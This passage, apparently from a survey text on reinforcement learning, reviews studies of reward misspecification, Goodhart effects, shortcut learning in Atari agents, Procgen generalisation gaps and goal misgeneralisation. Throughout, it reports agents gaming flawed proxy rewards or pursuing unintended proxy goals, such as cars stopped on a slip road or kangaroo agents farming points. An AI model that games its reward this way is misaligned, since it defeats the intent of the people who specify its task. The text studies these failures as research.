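Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran one of the first systematic experiments on how agents exploit flawed rewards in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They wrote nine proxy rewards across four simulated environments and paired each with a true reward for comparison. In the traffic environment, the agent controls a few cars among others that imitate human drivers. In the COVID environment, it tightens or relaxes social distancing rules for a simulated population based on Austin, Texas. In the glucose environment, it decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies.

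Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others used a similar-sounding measure, such as average speed instead of average commuting time. One measured the right thing in too small an area. Pan and colleagues trained an agent on each proxy and then scored it by the true reward. They mainly varied the size of the neural networks, increasing it by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

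| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Was the fall abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | No | – |
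| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | – |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | – |
| Glucose | Counts health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In five of the nine cases the larger agents earned less true reward, and in four of those the fall was abrupt. Pan and colleagues call these abrupt falls phase transitions, because the agent switches to a different kind of behaviour at a certain size. The clearest case is a motorway with a slip road. The designer wants short commutes but rewards high average speed. Small networks let their cars merge, which slows the traffic on the motorway slightly. Larger networks stop their cars on the slip road and never merge. The motorway traffic then keeps its speed, and the average speed goes up because the moving cars greatly outnumber the stopped ones. The average commuting time also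 goes up, because the stopped cars never reach their destinations.

This resembles the toy race, but here what the network can represent or learn limits the agent, rather than luck in exploration. Someone who tested only the small networks would have seen a sensible policy and a proxy that appeared to work.

The researchers also varied three other factors, with less clear results. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that undervalues smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had caused no such fall with this proxy. In traffic, letting the agent choose its acceleration more precisely lowered the true reward. In the COVID simulation, more testing gave the agent better information about infections, and the true reward fell slightly. But the proxy reward stayed about the same in the traffic and COVID experiments, so those results don't fit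 the simple explanation that a more capable agent gets more reward from a flawed proxy.

Two of the five failures also depend heavily on what counts as the true reward. The larger COVID agents imposed restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and restrictions low on average. This policy is bad only if there is a political penalty for acting before the danger is visible. The larger glucose agents lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, and found the safer treatment more expensive, but many patients would still prefer it. The traffic cases are better evidence because hardly anyone wants cars to wait on a slip road forever.

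Such failures can occur even when the proxy reward is positively correlated with the true reward. Pan and colleagues let each trained agent play 30 episodes and measured the correlation between the two rewards. It was positive in most cases, including some where the true reward had fallen, and was negative only for the speed reward at the merge. Each correlation was measured on episodes from a single policy, so it may not hold for a policy that behaves differently, and a larger network may learn such a policy.

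Because an abrupt fall gives little warning, the researchers tried to detect it without the true reward. They took a small agent that people had judged acceptable and measured how far another agent's choices differed from the small agent's. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a bad policy above an acceptable one, for which random guessing would score 50 per cent. Every detector they tried scored below 60 per cent on at least one task. On the COVID task, the worst scored 45 per cent and the best scored 88 per cent.

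All these agents were model-free. The traffic and COVID agents used PPO, the Riverraid agents used IMPALA, and the glucose agents used SAC, another method that learns a policy and Q-values directly. The experiment shows that larger model-free agents can exploit a flawed reward more than smaller ones, but it included no model-based agents for comparison.

### Why true reward can rise and then fall

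True reward often improves for a while before it declines. The toy race behaves this way if the agent learns to finish before it discovers the lagoon. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the pattern with the geometry of visit counts.

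Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. The possible points fill a solid shape with flat faces and corners, because an agent can't visit states in arbitrary proportions. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's return is how far its point lies in that direction. Training on a proxy reward moves the point roughly along the path that increases the proxy return fastest. While the point is inside the shape, it can move straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, this movement also increases the true return.

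Eventually the point reaches a face and cannot continue straight. It then moves along the face in whatever direction still increases the proxy, which may lower the true return.

In a two-dimensional example, the face is a horizontal ceiling. The proxy points upwards but leans 20 degrees to the right, and the true reward leans 20 degrees to the left, so the angle between them is 40 degrees. Until the point reaches the ceiling, each unit it moves in the proxy's direction raises the proxy return by 1 and the true return by cos 40°, or 0.77. At the ceiling the point turns right, and each further unit raises the proxy return by sin 20°, or 0.34, and lowers the true return by the same amount. If the true reward leaned 10 degrees to the right instead, both returns would keep rising. The true return can start to fall at a face only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between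 the proxy and a line perpendicular to that face.

In a real problem, the point meets many faces. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the rate at which the proxy return rises per unit of distance never increases along the steepest path. The path meets the faces more and more squarely, so the true return becomes more likely to fall as training continues.

Researchers estimated how often optimising a proxy reward first raises the true return and then lowers it. They generated small environments such as grids, trees and random transition tables. For each environment, they drew two random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and blended the two to make ten proxies at increasing distances from it. They then optimised each proxy with increasing strength. The true return rose and later fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. This figure includes even very small falls, and it depends on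 how the researchers sampled the environments and rewards. Proxies that people write for a purpose could do better or worse.

The geometry also suggests when to stop training. The designer has to supply an angle θ, the furthest that the true reward could plausibly be from the proxy. Training stops before the first step for which

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's direction)

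At this point the return under at least one reward within the angle θ of the proxy would begin to fall. In the drawing, the proxy's direction has length 1 and θ is 40 degrees, so the threshold is 0.64. Training continues below the ceiling, where the gain is 1 per unit, and stops at the ceiling, where the gain would drop to 0.34 and the true return would start to decline. If the designer were confident that the angle was at most 15 degrees, the threshold would be 0.26 and training could safely continue along the ceiling.

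The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it often stopped the agent while the true return was still rising. The rule guards against the worst reward within the angle, and the real one is usually not the worst. The average loss ranged from about 10 per cent in the random environments to 44 per cent on grids with a cliff edge. In half the random environments the loss was close to zero, and in some runs the rule produced more true reward than full optimisation. If the designer's angle is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. The rule also requires the visit counts, which an agent in a large environment can only estimate, and estimating them takes extra work.

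Karwowski and colleagues computed their policies by value iteration, the same repeated calculation that solved the nine-square maze without the agent making a move. Value iteration uses the exact transition function, so the agents whose true return fell had a perfect model of their environment.

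## How much do agents lose when a game or level changes slightly?

In the Atari game Pong, the agent moves a paddle up and down one side of the screen and tries to hit a ball past an opponent that the game controls. A match ends when one side has 21 points, and the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21. Agents trained with DQN or PPO typically score 18 or 19, but they lose heavily if the opponent stands still while the ball is moving toward the agent, even though this change should make the game easier.

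### The Pong shortcut

In Pong, the opponent follows the height of the ball with a small delay. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of over 99 per cent between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. An agent can therefore position its own paddle by the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, and nobody could tell from its score. The opponent's paddle may even be the more reliable guide, because the ball flickers. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a feature like this, which predicts the right action in training but has no dependable connection with the task.

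Delfosse and colleagues found this shortcut with agents they had built so that a person could follow each decision. The agent starts from a list of the objects on the screen, with their positions, sizes and colours. Fixed formulas then calculate values such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one. A small neural network, trained with PPO, chooses an action from these numbers. Another algorithm then copies the network's behaviour into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. In a skiing game, one question is whether the left flag is more than 15 pixels away from the skier.

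The researchers followed the tree's branches for a position in Pong and found that the agent chose its action based on the vertical distance between the two paddles, largely ignoring the ball.

An agent that works directly from the screen image has no such tree to read, so researchers often inspect it with importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the network's output. For PPO and DQN agents in Pong, the maps highlighted both paddles and the ball, as one might expect for a player who understood the game. The maps would not have raised suspicion of a problem, because they show where the relevant information is but not how the network uses it.

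The researchers therefore made the opponent's paddle invisible in one version of the game, although it went on playing as usual. The readable agents and the image-based PPO agents both fell to about the level of random play, and DQN agents had similar losses. This test alone does not prove that the agents relied on the opponent's paddle, since a network might also fail because a Pong screen with only one paddle is unfamiliar.

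In the other version, the opponent's paddle stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball, until the agent hits the ball back. All the objects look as they did in training, but the opponent's paddle no longer shows where the ball is going. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) reports that PPO agents' average score fell from 16.0 in the ordinary game to −12.6 against this "lazy" opponent. A random player scores about −20. PPO agents trained against the lazy opponent reached 18.1, so that opponent is no harder to beat.

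Delfosse and colleagues easily repaired the readable agent by deleting the opponent from its list of objects and training it again. The new agent could play both ordinary Pong and the version with the invisible paddle, and it won points with steep shots that the opponent had trouble reaching. The new agent was still model-free. The first had relied on the paddle because ordinary Pong didn't reward it more for relying on the ball.

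### Simplified Atari games

Researchers had tested Atari agents on altered games before. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky and colleagues trained a model-free agent on Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, and found that it did poorly after small changes such as moving the paddle slightly higher. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018), Farebrother, Machado and Bowling found that DQN agents also did poorly on other versions of their training games. But some of those versions were harder. People would also score lower in a harder game, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the agent learned the wrong thing.

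Delfosse, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, avoided this problem by mostly using changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. The source code of the Atari games is not public, so their software changes the game's memory while it is running. To produce the lazy Pong opponent, it writes the opponent's previous height back into memory whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, so the paddle stays where it was. The same technique can recolour a boxer, stop the traffic on a road or remove every enemy. The collection, called HackAtari, grew from 50 variations of 16 games in 2024 to more than 224 variations of 33 games a year later.

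The researchers tested six kinds of image-based agent: DQN, three of its descendants (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), PPO and IMPALA. All had trained on the ordinary games for 200 million frames, about 39 days of continuous play at the console's 60 frames per second, and then played the altered games with no further training. Below are some results for three of these agents, with the score in the ordinary game followed by the score in the altered one.

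| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stops after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Boxing: the agent's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball have a new colour | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout: all bricks have the same colour | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
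| Space Invaders: shields are three pixels to the right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Frostbite: ice floes are aligned and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

In Freeway the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and a collision sends it back. With all the cars stopped, crossing is trivial, but the DQN agents never got across. In Boxing, recolouring one boxer doesn't change the rules or the best way to play, but all three agents lost their entire advantage over the opponent after the change.

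Raw scores are hard to compare between games, so the researchers calculated a performance change:

[(altered score − random player's altered score) − (ordinary score − random player's ordinary score)] / |ordinary score − random player's ordinary score|

Suppose a random player scores −20 in both versions of Pong. The PPO agent then scored 38 points more than the random player in the ordinary game and 5 points more in the altered one, so its performance change is (5 − 38) / 38, or about −87 per cent. A value of −100 per cent would mean the agent plays the altered game no better than a random player.

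IMPALA lost more than half its performance, after subtracting the score from random play, in 10 of the 15 games that the researchers also gave to people. Its raw score fell by more than half in nine. The other image-based agents generally lost more. Across all 17 games and about 30 variations, every type of agent had a large average loss, although IMPALA's average on the altered games was still above the human reference score.

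The losses varied widely between agents and between changes. IMPALA lost only about a tenth of its performance against the lazy Pong opponent and did slightly better in Freeway when the cars stopped. Recolouring the Breakout bricks did not harm the DQN and PPO agents, but recolouring the paddle and ball ruined their play. All six agents are model-free, so the lack of a model cannot explain why some kept their skill when others lost it.

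The researchers suggest that IMPALA benefits from how it collects experience and corrects for outdated experience. IMPALA also used a larger network than DQN, which might matter more. A comparison with PPO could help separate the two explanations, but the paper describes PPO's network as the standard small one in one place and as similar to IMPALA's in another.

### People on the same games

To check that the changes simplified the games, the researchers recruited people through Prolific, an online platform for studies. The paper reports 128 participants in one place and 134 in another. Their average age was 33, and they were not professional players. Each person practised the ordinary version of one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for 15 minutes as a test, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes.

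People's average scores rose on 13 of the 15 games, usually by a large amount. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where robberies were worth more but police cars constantly chased the player, so the change did not clearly make the game simpler. All five kinds of agent tested on that version scored zero. People also did worse in a new Ms. Pac-Man maze, though their scores fell much less than those of any of the image-based agents. The researchers suspect that the players were tired or had memorised a safe route through the first maze, which would be a form of overfitting.

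People did much better than the agents, but they had several advantages, most obviously prior knowledge. Someone playing Freeway for the first time already knows that a parked car will not run over a chicken. The agent has trained only on roads where the cars move, so it has not learned what to do when they are parked. The study therefore cannot show whether people did better because they learn differently or because they knew more when they started.

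People could also keep learning during the 15 minutes they spent on the altered game, while the agents' networks were fixed. In the nine-square maze, the Q-learning agent got away from the blocked passage only if it could keep learning. Because everyone played the altered version last, some of the improvement may have come from practice.

The researchers picked 15 variations on which most agents did worse and on which they expected people to do at least as well as before. That is a sensible way to show a difference between agents and people, but "10 of 15" therefore does not estimate how often a small change would harm IMPALA.

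A percentage change also doesn't show how good the players were to begin with. In the smaller test in *HackAtari*, at least three people played each game, and they averaged −13.7 in ordinary Pong and −12.2 against the lazy opponent. The PPO agent fell from 16.0 to −12.6 with the same change, which left it about as good as these beginners.

Some of the zeros may have causes other than a failure to generalise. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues found that punching monkeys on the way earns more points. Agents commonly stay on the bottom floor and punch. If the monkeys are removed, these agents lose their source of points, and they have never learned to climb. In *HackAtari*, even PPO agents that trained on the version without enemies scored zero, presumably because they never reached the joey or anything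 else that earned points. The zero in the table is therefore partly a result of specification gaming and partly a problem of exploration. The lazy Pong opponent and one-armed Boxing are better tests of generalisation, because PPO agents that trained on the altered versions learned to play them well, while those that trained on the ordinary versions played them badly. In one-armed Boxing, the first group scored 82.2 and the second scored 1.9.

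These objections weaken the claim in the 2025 paper's title more than the evidence that agents are fragile. Prior knowledge may explain why a red boxer doesn't confuse a person, but the color change still left an agent with weeks of practice unable to box.

The study provides less evidence about the role of a world model, because it did not test a model-based agent. It mentions Dreamer, which learns to predict its environment and trains its policy on those predictions, but only as background. An agent with a learned model might have lost just as much performance on the same games, especially if its model also depended on the colour of a boxer.

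### Agents that start from objects

Several agents in the study receive information about objects instead of the raw image. Some get a simplified picture in which everything except the objects is hidden or replaced by plain shapes. Others get a list of objects and positions, including a decision-tree agent of the type that revealed the Pong shortcut. The decision-tree agents had the smallest average loss, about 20 per cent, and lost less than 30 per cent on 9 of the 15 games.

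These agents coped well with new colours, as expected, because they receive a boxer's position as a pair of numbers or a plain shape. Changes to how a game works still caused large losses in most cases. An agent can know which objects are on the screen without knowing which of them matter. Researchers found the Pong shortcut, for example, in an agent that had a good description of the ball.

The object-based agents all trained with PPO, so they were model-free, like the image-based ones. Their smaller losses show that a better description of the screen can make a model-free agent more robust. But some of their advantage came from being given almost error-free object lists from the game's memory. A system that had to find the objects itself would make mistakes. In an earlier test, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues hid 5 per cent of the objects at random and shifted the others by a few pixels.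 Neural-network agents trained with these errors still learned to play eight of nine games about as well as they did without them, and did noticeably worse only in Kangaroo.

### Atari games with editable rules

A researcher who changes a game through its memory can only alter what the game stores there. The positions of the ladders in Kangaroo, for instance, are fixed in the program. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) took the more laborious route of rewriting more than 45 games in code that anyone can edit. With this code, a researcher can move the ladders, replace the pictures of the characters, or turn a bonus into a penalty.

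The new versions also run on graphics processors, thousands of copies at a time. A PPO agent can complete 100 million steps of training from images in less than an hour on a single processor. This speed makes it practical to train agents on the altered games as well as test them there. Training on the altered games was the control that helped to interpret the results for Pong and Kangaroo.

In a first experiment, the researchers trained PPO agents on 15 of the rewritten games and tested them on modified versions without further training. Performance fell on most modifications, including some that made the game simpler and some that only changed its graphics. Most runs lasted 10 million steps. The experiment again included no model-based agent, although the researchers suggest using the collection for research on planning and world models.

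The rewritten games are close imitations of the originals, with small differences in timing, collisions and random events. The researchers compared learning curves to check that the two versions are about equally difficult for agents, but they do not expect a policy trained on one to work on the other. Differences that hardly matter to a human player may stop a policy from transferring.

*JAXtari* also raises the question of what should count as a fair test. If someone turns a bonus into a penalty without changing how it looks, an agent that keeps collecting it will lose points even though it is as skilled as before, because the task has changed and nothing on the screen shows it. Delfosse and colleagues recommend reporting changes to appearance, rules and rewards separately, because a single average would be hard to interpret.

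Kristian Kersting's group at the Technical University of Darmstadt produced all of these recent Atari studies. The older results for Breakout and DQN came from other researchers and are consistent with them, but an independent test on the simplified games would be useful.

### New levels of the same game

An Atari game usually starts much the same way each time, so an agent can do well by learning responses that work only in that game world. This is harder in games with many generated levels. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced one such game, CoinRun, in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The agent runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. A program generates each level from a number called a seed, so experimenters can train the agent on levels from one set of seeds and test it on levels from another. In 2020, Cobbe and colleagues extended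 the idea with Procgen, a collection of 16 games with generated levels.

In Procgen, the layout, textures and object positions vary between levels, but the rules stay the same. A common setup is to train an agent on 200 levels, test it on others from the same generator, and report the difference between its training and test returns, called the generalisation gap.

In both CoinRun and Procgen, the gap between an agent's performance on familiar levels and on new ones shrinks as the number of training levels increases. With one level, an agent can memorise a series of moves that works. With a few hundred, it can still recognise many of the levels and respond to each differently, but this becomes less useful as more are added. The gap can shrink slowly, and in CoinRun agents still did clearly better on familiar levels after training on thousands of them.

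These agents were model-free, so the result shows that more varied experience can reduce the losses without adding a model. But it helps only with the kinds of variation that the training levels include. The CoinRun generator varied the obstacles and scenery but always placed the coin at the end of the level, so it did not prepare agents for the experiment in which researchers moved the coin.

### What a generalisation gap leaves out

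A gap is the difference between two returns, so it does not show whether either return is good. An agent that learned nothing would have a gap of about zero. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, proposes comparing both returns with that of a player who chooses actions at random on the same levels. The random player's return takes only minutes to measure.

Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each of eight Procgen games and tested them on 100 new levels. Each game had six training runs, three with each of two network designs. He tested every trained network twice, once drawing actions at random according to the policy's probabilities and once always taking the most probable action, which is called greedy selection. Here are the average returns on new levels for five of the games, along with the gap when agents sampled their actions.

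| Game | Random player | Agent samples actions | Agent takes likeliest action | Gap when sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 1.22 |
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | −0.23 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 0.02 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 1.54 |

Miner and Heist have almost the same gap, but the agents compare very differently with a random player on new levels. In Miner, the sampling agent scored 5.1 times as much as the random player, so it had learned something that carried over. In Heist, it did no better than the random player. A level of Heist gives a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure, so the agent completed about 29 per cent of the new levels and the random player about 32 per cent.

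The CoinRun agents were not very good on either set of levels, so the small gap of 0.02 between the two doesn't mean they generalised nearly perfectly.

The results for Miner also depend heavily on how the agent chooses its actions. With the same network weights, the greedy agent earned 0.60, about half as much as the random player. The greedy agent scored lower than the random player in all six runs, whereas the sampling agent scored higher in all six.

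A trained policy could do worse than chance in the nine-square maze once the passage is blocked. Suppose a policy-gradient agent stands in C1, facing the new wall, and has a probability of 0.6 for "up", 0.3 for "left" and 0.05 for each of the other two moves. Only "left" gets it out of the square. If the agent samples its actions, it will leave after about three attempts on average, while a random player, with a probability of 0.25 for every move, will need about four. A greedy agent, which always takes the most probable move, will keep trying to go up and never leave.

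Keshari considers this kind of repeated failure plausible in Procgen but did not demonstrate it directly. He did test another explanation, which involves duplicate actions. Procgen always offers 15 actions, and in some games several do the same thing. In Miner, for example, three actions move the agent left. If the policy gives each of them a probability of 0.15 and gives another action 0.2, the greedy agent will choose that other action, even though moving left has a total probability of 0.45. Keshari added up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing the likeliest, but the agents still did worse than random in Miner and Heist.

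Greedy choice helped in Fruitbot and made little difference in StarPilot, where the policies were less random. Researchers therefore need to know which method produced each gap before comparing them. Keshari examined the published code of 12 Procgen projects. All 11 that tested agents on new levels sampled the actions of their policy-gradient agents, so the poor greedy results do not suggest that those projects' gaps are wrong. But in nine of the 11, the test code did not set the method explicitly.

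The same issue could affect some of the Atari results. The evaluation settings in the HackAtari study include a 0.001 probability of a random action, so a DQN agent almost always takes the action with the highest Q-value. Some of the zero scores in Freeway might come from an agent repeating one useless move. The game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, as is usual in such tests, but that would not help an agent that keeps choosing the same action.

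Keshari's study is small. He is an independent researcher and the paper's only author, and he wrote his statistical analysis plan after seeing some early results. Most of the agents trained for 8 million steps instead of the standard 25 million. His agents were weak players, with an average score of 0.19 on new levels. On this scale, which Cobbe and colleagues use for Procgen, an agent trained without seeing the screen scores about 0 and a perfect agent scores 1. A stronger policy is often more certain about its actions, in which case greedy choice would do less damage.

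Longer training did not help on new levels in Heist, however. Keshari trained agents on three of the games for 25 million steps, and also changed the number of copies of the game that ran in parallel. In Heist, the return on the training levels rose to 6.94, about twice the random player's 3.54. On new levels it was 3.00, against 3.15 for the random player. The gap between training and new levels grew from 1.54 to 3.94, entirely because the agents had improved on the 200 training levels.

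## Do failing agents lose their skill or pursue another goal?

Agents that earn a low return on new levels, as the Heist agents did, may have lost their skill or may be pursuing a different goal (goal misgeneralisation). Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) investigated this in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by moving the reward and watching where the agents went.

### The moved coin

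Koch and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin is always at the far right. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random place that the agents could still reach. The agents still got through the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level unless they ran into it by accident. The researchers also tested a CoinRun agent that another team had trained, and it did the same.

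The researchers counted an agent that died or got stuck as having lost its skill, and one that missed the coin but reached the end as having kept its skill but gone to the wrong place. They then trained more agents with the coin in a random place 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent of the time. At 2 per cent, agents ran past the coin to the end only about a third as often as agents trained with the coin always at the end, and they did so even less often at the higher percentages. But the agents trained with some randomly placed coins also died or got stuck more often, so some of them failed in a different way instead of getting the coin.

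Koch and colleagues called running past the coin a failure of objective robustness. A later version of their paper, in 2022, called it goal misgeneralisation, which is now the more common name. Goal misgeneralisation differs from specification gaming because the agent does badly even by the reward it trained on. In training, an agent that went to the end of the level earned as much reward as one that went for the coin. The researchers concede that it may seem unreasonable to expect an agent to pick the coin when nothing in its experience distinguished the two goals. A model-based agent that had to learn from the same levels what brings reward would face the same ambiguity.

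Researchers call the end of the level a proxy goal. Nobody chose it as a target, so it differs from a proxy reward, which a designer chooses and the agent receives.

### Corners, gems and keys

The same thing happened in mazes. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

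Another agent learned to fetch a yellow gem from random places in a maze, so it couldn't learn to go to a fixed position instead. The researchers then let it choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star, though it occasionally got stuck in a corner. The training reward covered only yellow gems, so neither choice was a mistake by that standard. But choosing the star would be a bad result for someone who wanted an agent that collects gems.

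In a third maze, the agent collected keys to open chests. Each chest used up one key, and only opening a chest earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before it opened the last chest, which delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed how many it was carrying.

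Koch and colleagues give three conditions for this kind of failure:

1. The training environment is varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work elsewhere.
2. Some proxy goal earns roughly the same reward as the intended goal in training.
3. The two goals require different behaviour in the new environment.

The conditions are plausibly necessary but not sufficient, because an agent might still learn the intended goal when they hold. The researchers expect a proxy goal to be more likely if it is simpler than the intended one, if the agent reaches it more often, or if the true reward is hard to predict without it. In the last case, a larger network might help because it could predict the true reward better. Their experiments did not test these factors separately.

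### A goal or a habit?

Koch and colleagues take their definition of a goal from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In his view, a system has a goal if describing it as having that goal helps to predict what it does. By this definition, an agent can have a goal without representing it anywhere in its network.

The CoinRun result is ambiguous because an agent with a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles would miss the coin and reach the end of the level, just as an agent with the goal of reaching the end would. Koch and colleagues describe the agent both ways, calling its objective "reach the far right end of the level" in one place and its proxy "move right" in another. The maze with the cheese is better evidence of a goal. Its corridors branch and turn, so an agent often has to move left or down to reach the top right corner, and a simple habit of moving up and right would leave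 it in a dead end.

PPO trained two parts of the CoinRun agent: an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates the return. The two share most of a network, but the actor does not use the critic's estimate when it chooses an action. They learned different proxies. When the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the actor kept moving right, while the critic assigned a high value to the wall. Maps of the pixels that affected the critic's estimate also suggest that the wall affected the estimate more than the coin did. "Reach the end" therefore describes the critic fairly well, but "move right" better describes the agent's behavior.

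An experimenter can separate a goal from a habit by choosing situations in which they lead to different actions. One could start the CoinRun agent to the right of its supposed destination, or block the direct route and see whether it takes a detour. Koch and colleagues also describe a statistical test, based on a method that Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed in 2018. It compares two explanations of a path through a grid of 20 by 20 squares:

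- The path came from an agent that takes the shortest route to some square, with occasional random moves. Every accessible square is a possible goal.
- The path came from a "device", a fixed rule that chooses a move according to what is directly ahead: an empty square, a wall, the start or the goal. The device also makes occasional random moves.

The test averages the path's probability over all the goals, and separately over all the rules. Each rule assigns one of four moves to each of four things that could be ahead, so there are 4⁴ = 256 rules. Suppose the path runs straight to the right across an open grid. A quarter of the rules (64) respond to an empty square by moving right, and all of these predict the path. The goals that predict it best are the squares further along the same row, at most 19 out of 400, so a rule is the better explanation. But if paths from many starting points turn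 several times in open space and end at the same square, a device can produce them only through a series of lucky random moves, and a goal becomes the better explanation.

Koch and colleagues designed this test around artificial paths that imitate the behaviour of trained agents. The test also depends on which rules count as devices. A more complicated rule, such as one that can see the whole maze, could produce any path that a goal-directed agent could, so counting it as a device would remove the distinction between devices and agents.

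### Which object does the agent choose?

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents many choices between objects that the agents had not trained on. The objects appeared in random places, so a habit of moving in one direction could not explain a consistent preference.

Brown and Young's mazes have 8 by 8 squares and contain a coloured shape as the goal. Reaching it gives a reward of 1, every other step gives a reward of -0.1, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. There are 12 possible goal objects, which combine three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Brown and Young trained 12 agents with PPO, one for each object. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy further on a different red or black object, which produced 96 more agents. The main analysis covers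 these 108 agents.

For the tests, the researchers added green objects and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects, which form 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if any.

Each agent's choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, as in the Elo ratings of chess players. If two objects differ by 200 points, the agent should choose the higher-scoring one about 76 per cent of the time. They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each of the rest. Their predictions were right 89.7 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. That figure excludes near-ties and covers 298 agents, including 190 that they trained for a later part of the study, in which some training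 mazes also contained an irrelevant object.

One score per object can work this well only if the preferences are mostly consistent. If an agent usually chose a red cross over a blue ring, and a blue ring over a black plus, but the black plus over the red cross, no set of scores could describe its choices. The training reward didn't require this consistency, because no agent in the main analysis had seen two objects at once during training.

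The agents did not pursue every object, though. On average, an object scored lower than reaching neither. An agent can therefore clearly prefer some new objects to others and still fail to reach most of them, so a single agent may show both a misplaced goal and a loss of skill.

Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour, whereas the agent that preferred a yellow star to a red gem seemed to follow colour. The cross had the strongest influence. Black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. The balance between shape and colour depended on the particular features. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to other red objects, whereas one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and showed little preference for diamonds. The two studies also used different networks and pictures, so neither shows that agents in general follow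 shape or colour.

Early goals persisted through later training. An agent that trained on a blue object and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue and the first object's shape, although neither had earned it any reward in the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. For example, when trained on a red cross, an agent that already pursued a red object learned to value the cross shape much less than an untrained agent did. Brown and Young compare this with gradient starvation, in which features that a network has already learned hinder the learning of others.

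### A small model of how preferences form

Brown and Young tried to predict these preferences using only the list of goals an agent had trained on. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's network of 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates training on those numbers.

The model describes an object by its features φ, a list of ten entries, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. The entries for the object's own colour and shape are 1 and the others are 0. The ten adjustable numbers are called w. The value of an object is

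v = φ · S w

where S is a table of fixed numbers that sets how strongly each feature affects learning and how far the agent confuses one feature with another. When objects a and b are both in the maze, the predicted probability of reaching a first is

P(a) = exp(vₐ) / [exp(vₐ) + exp(v_b) + 1]

The 1 stands for reaching neither.

To imitate a training stage in which the goal is the only object, the model calculates the probability p = exp(v) / [exp(v) + 1] of reaching it. It then changes w in small steps to increase

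J = p + τ h(p)

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second, h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), is largest when p is one half, so it stops the simulated agent from becoming perfect. The gradient of J shows the direction and size of each step:

∇J = (1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ

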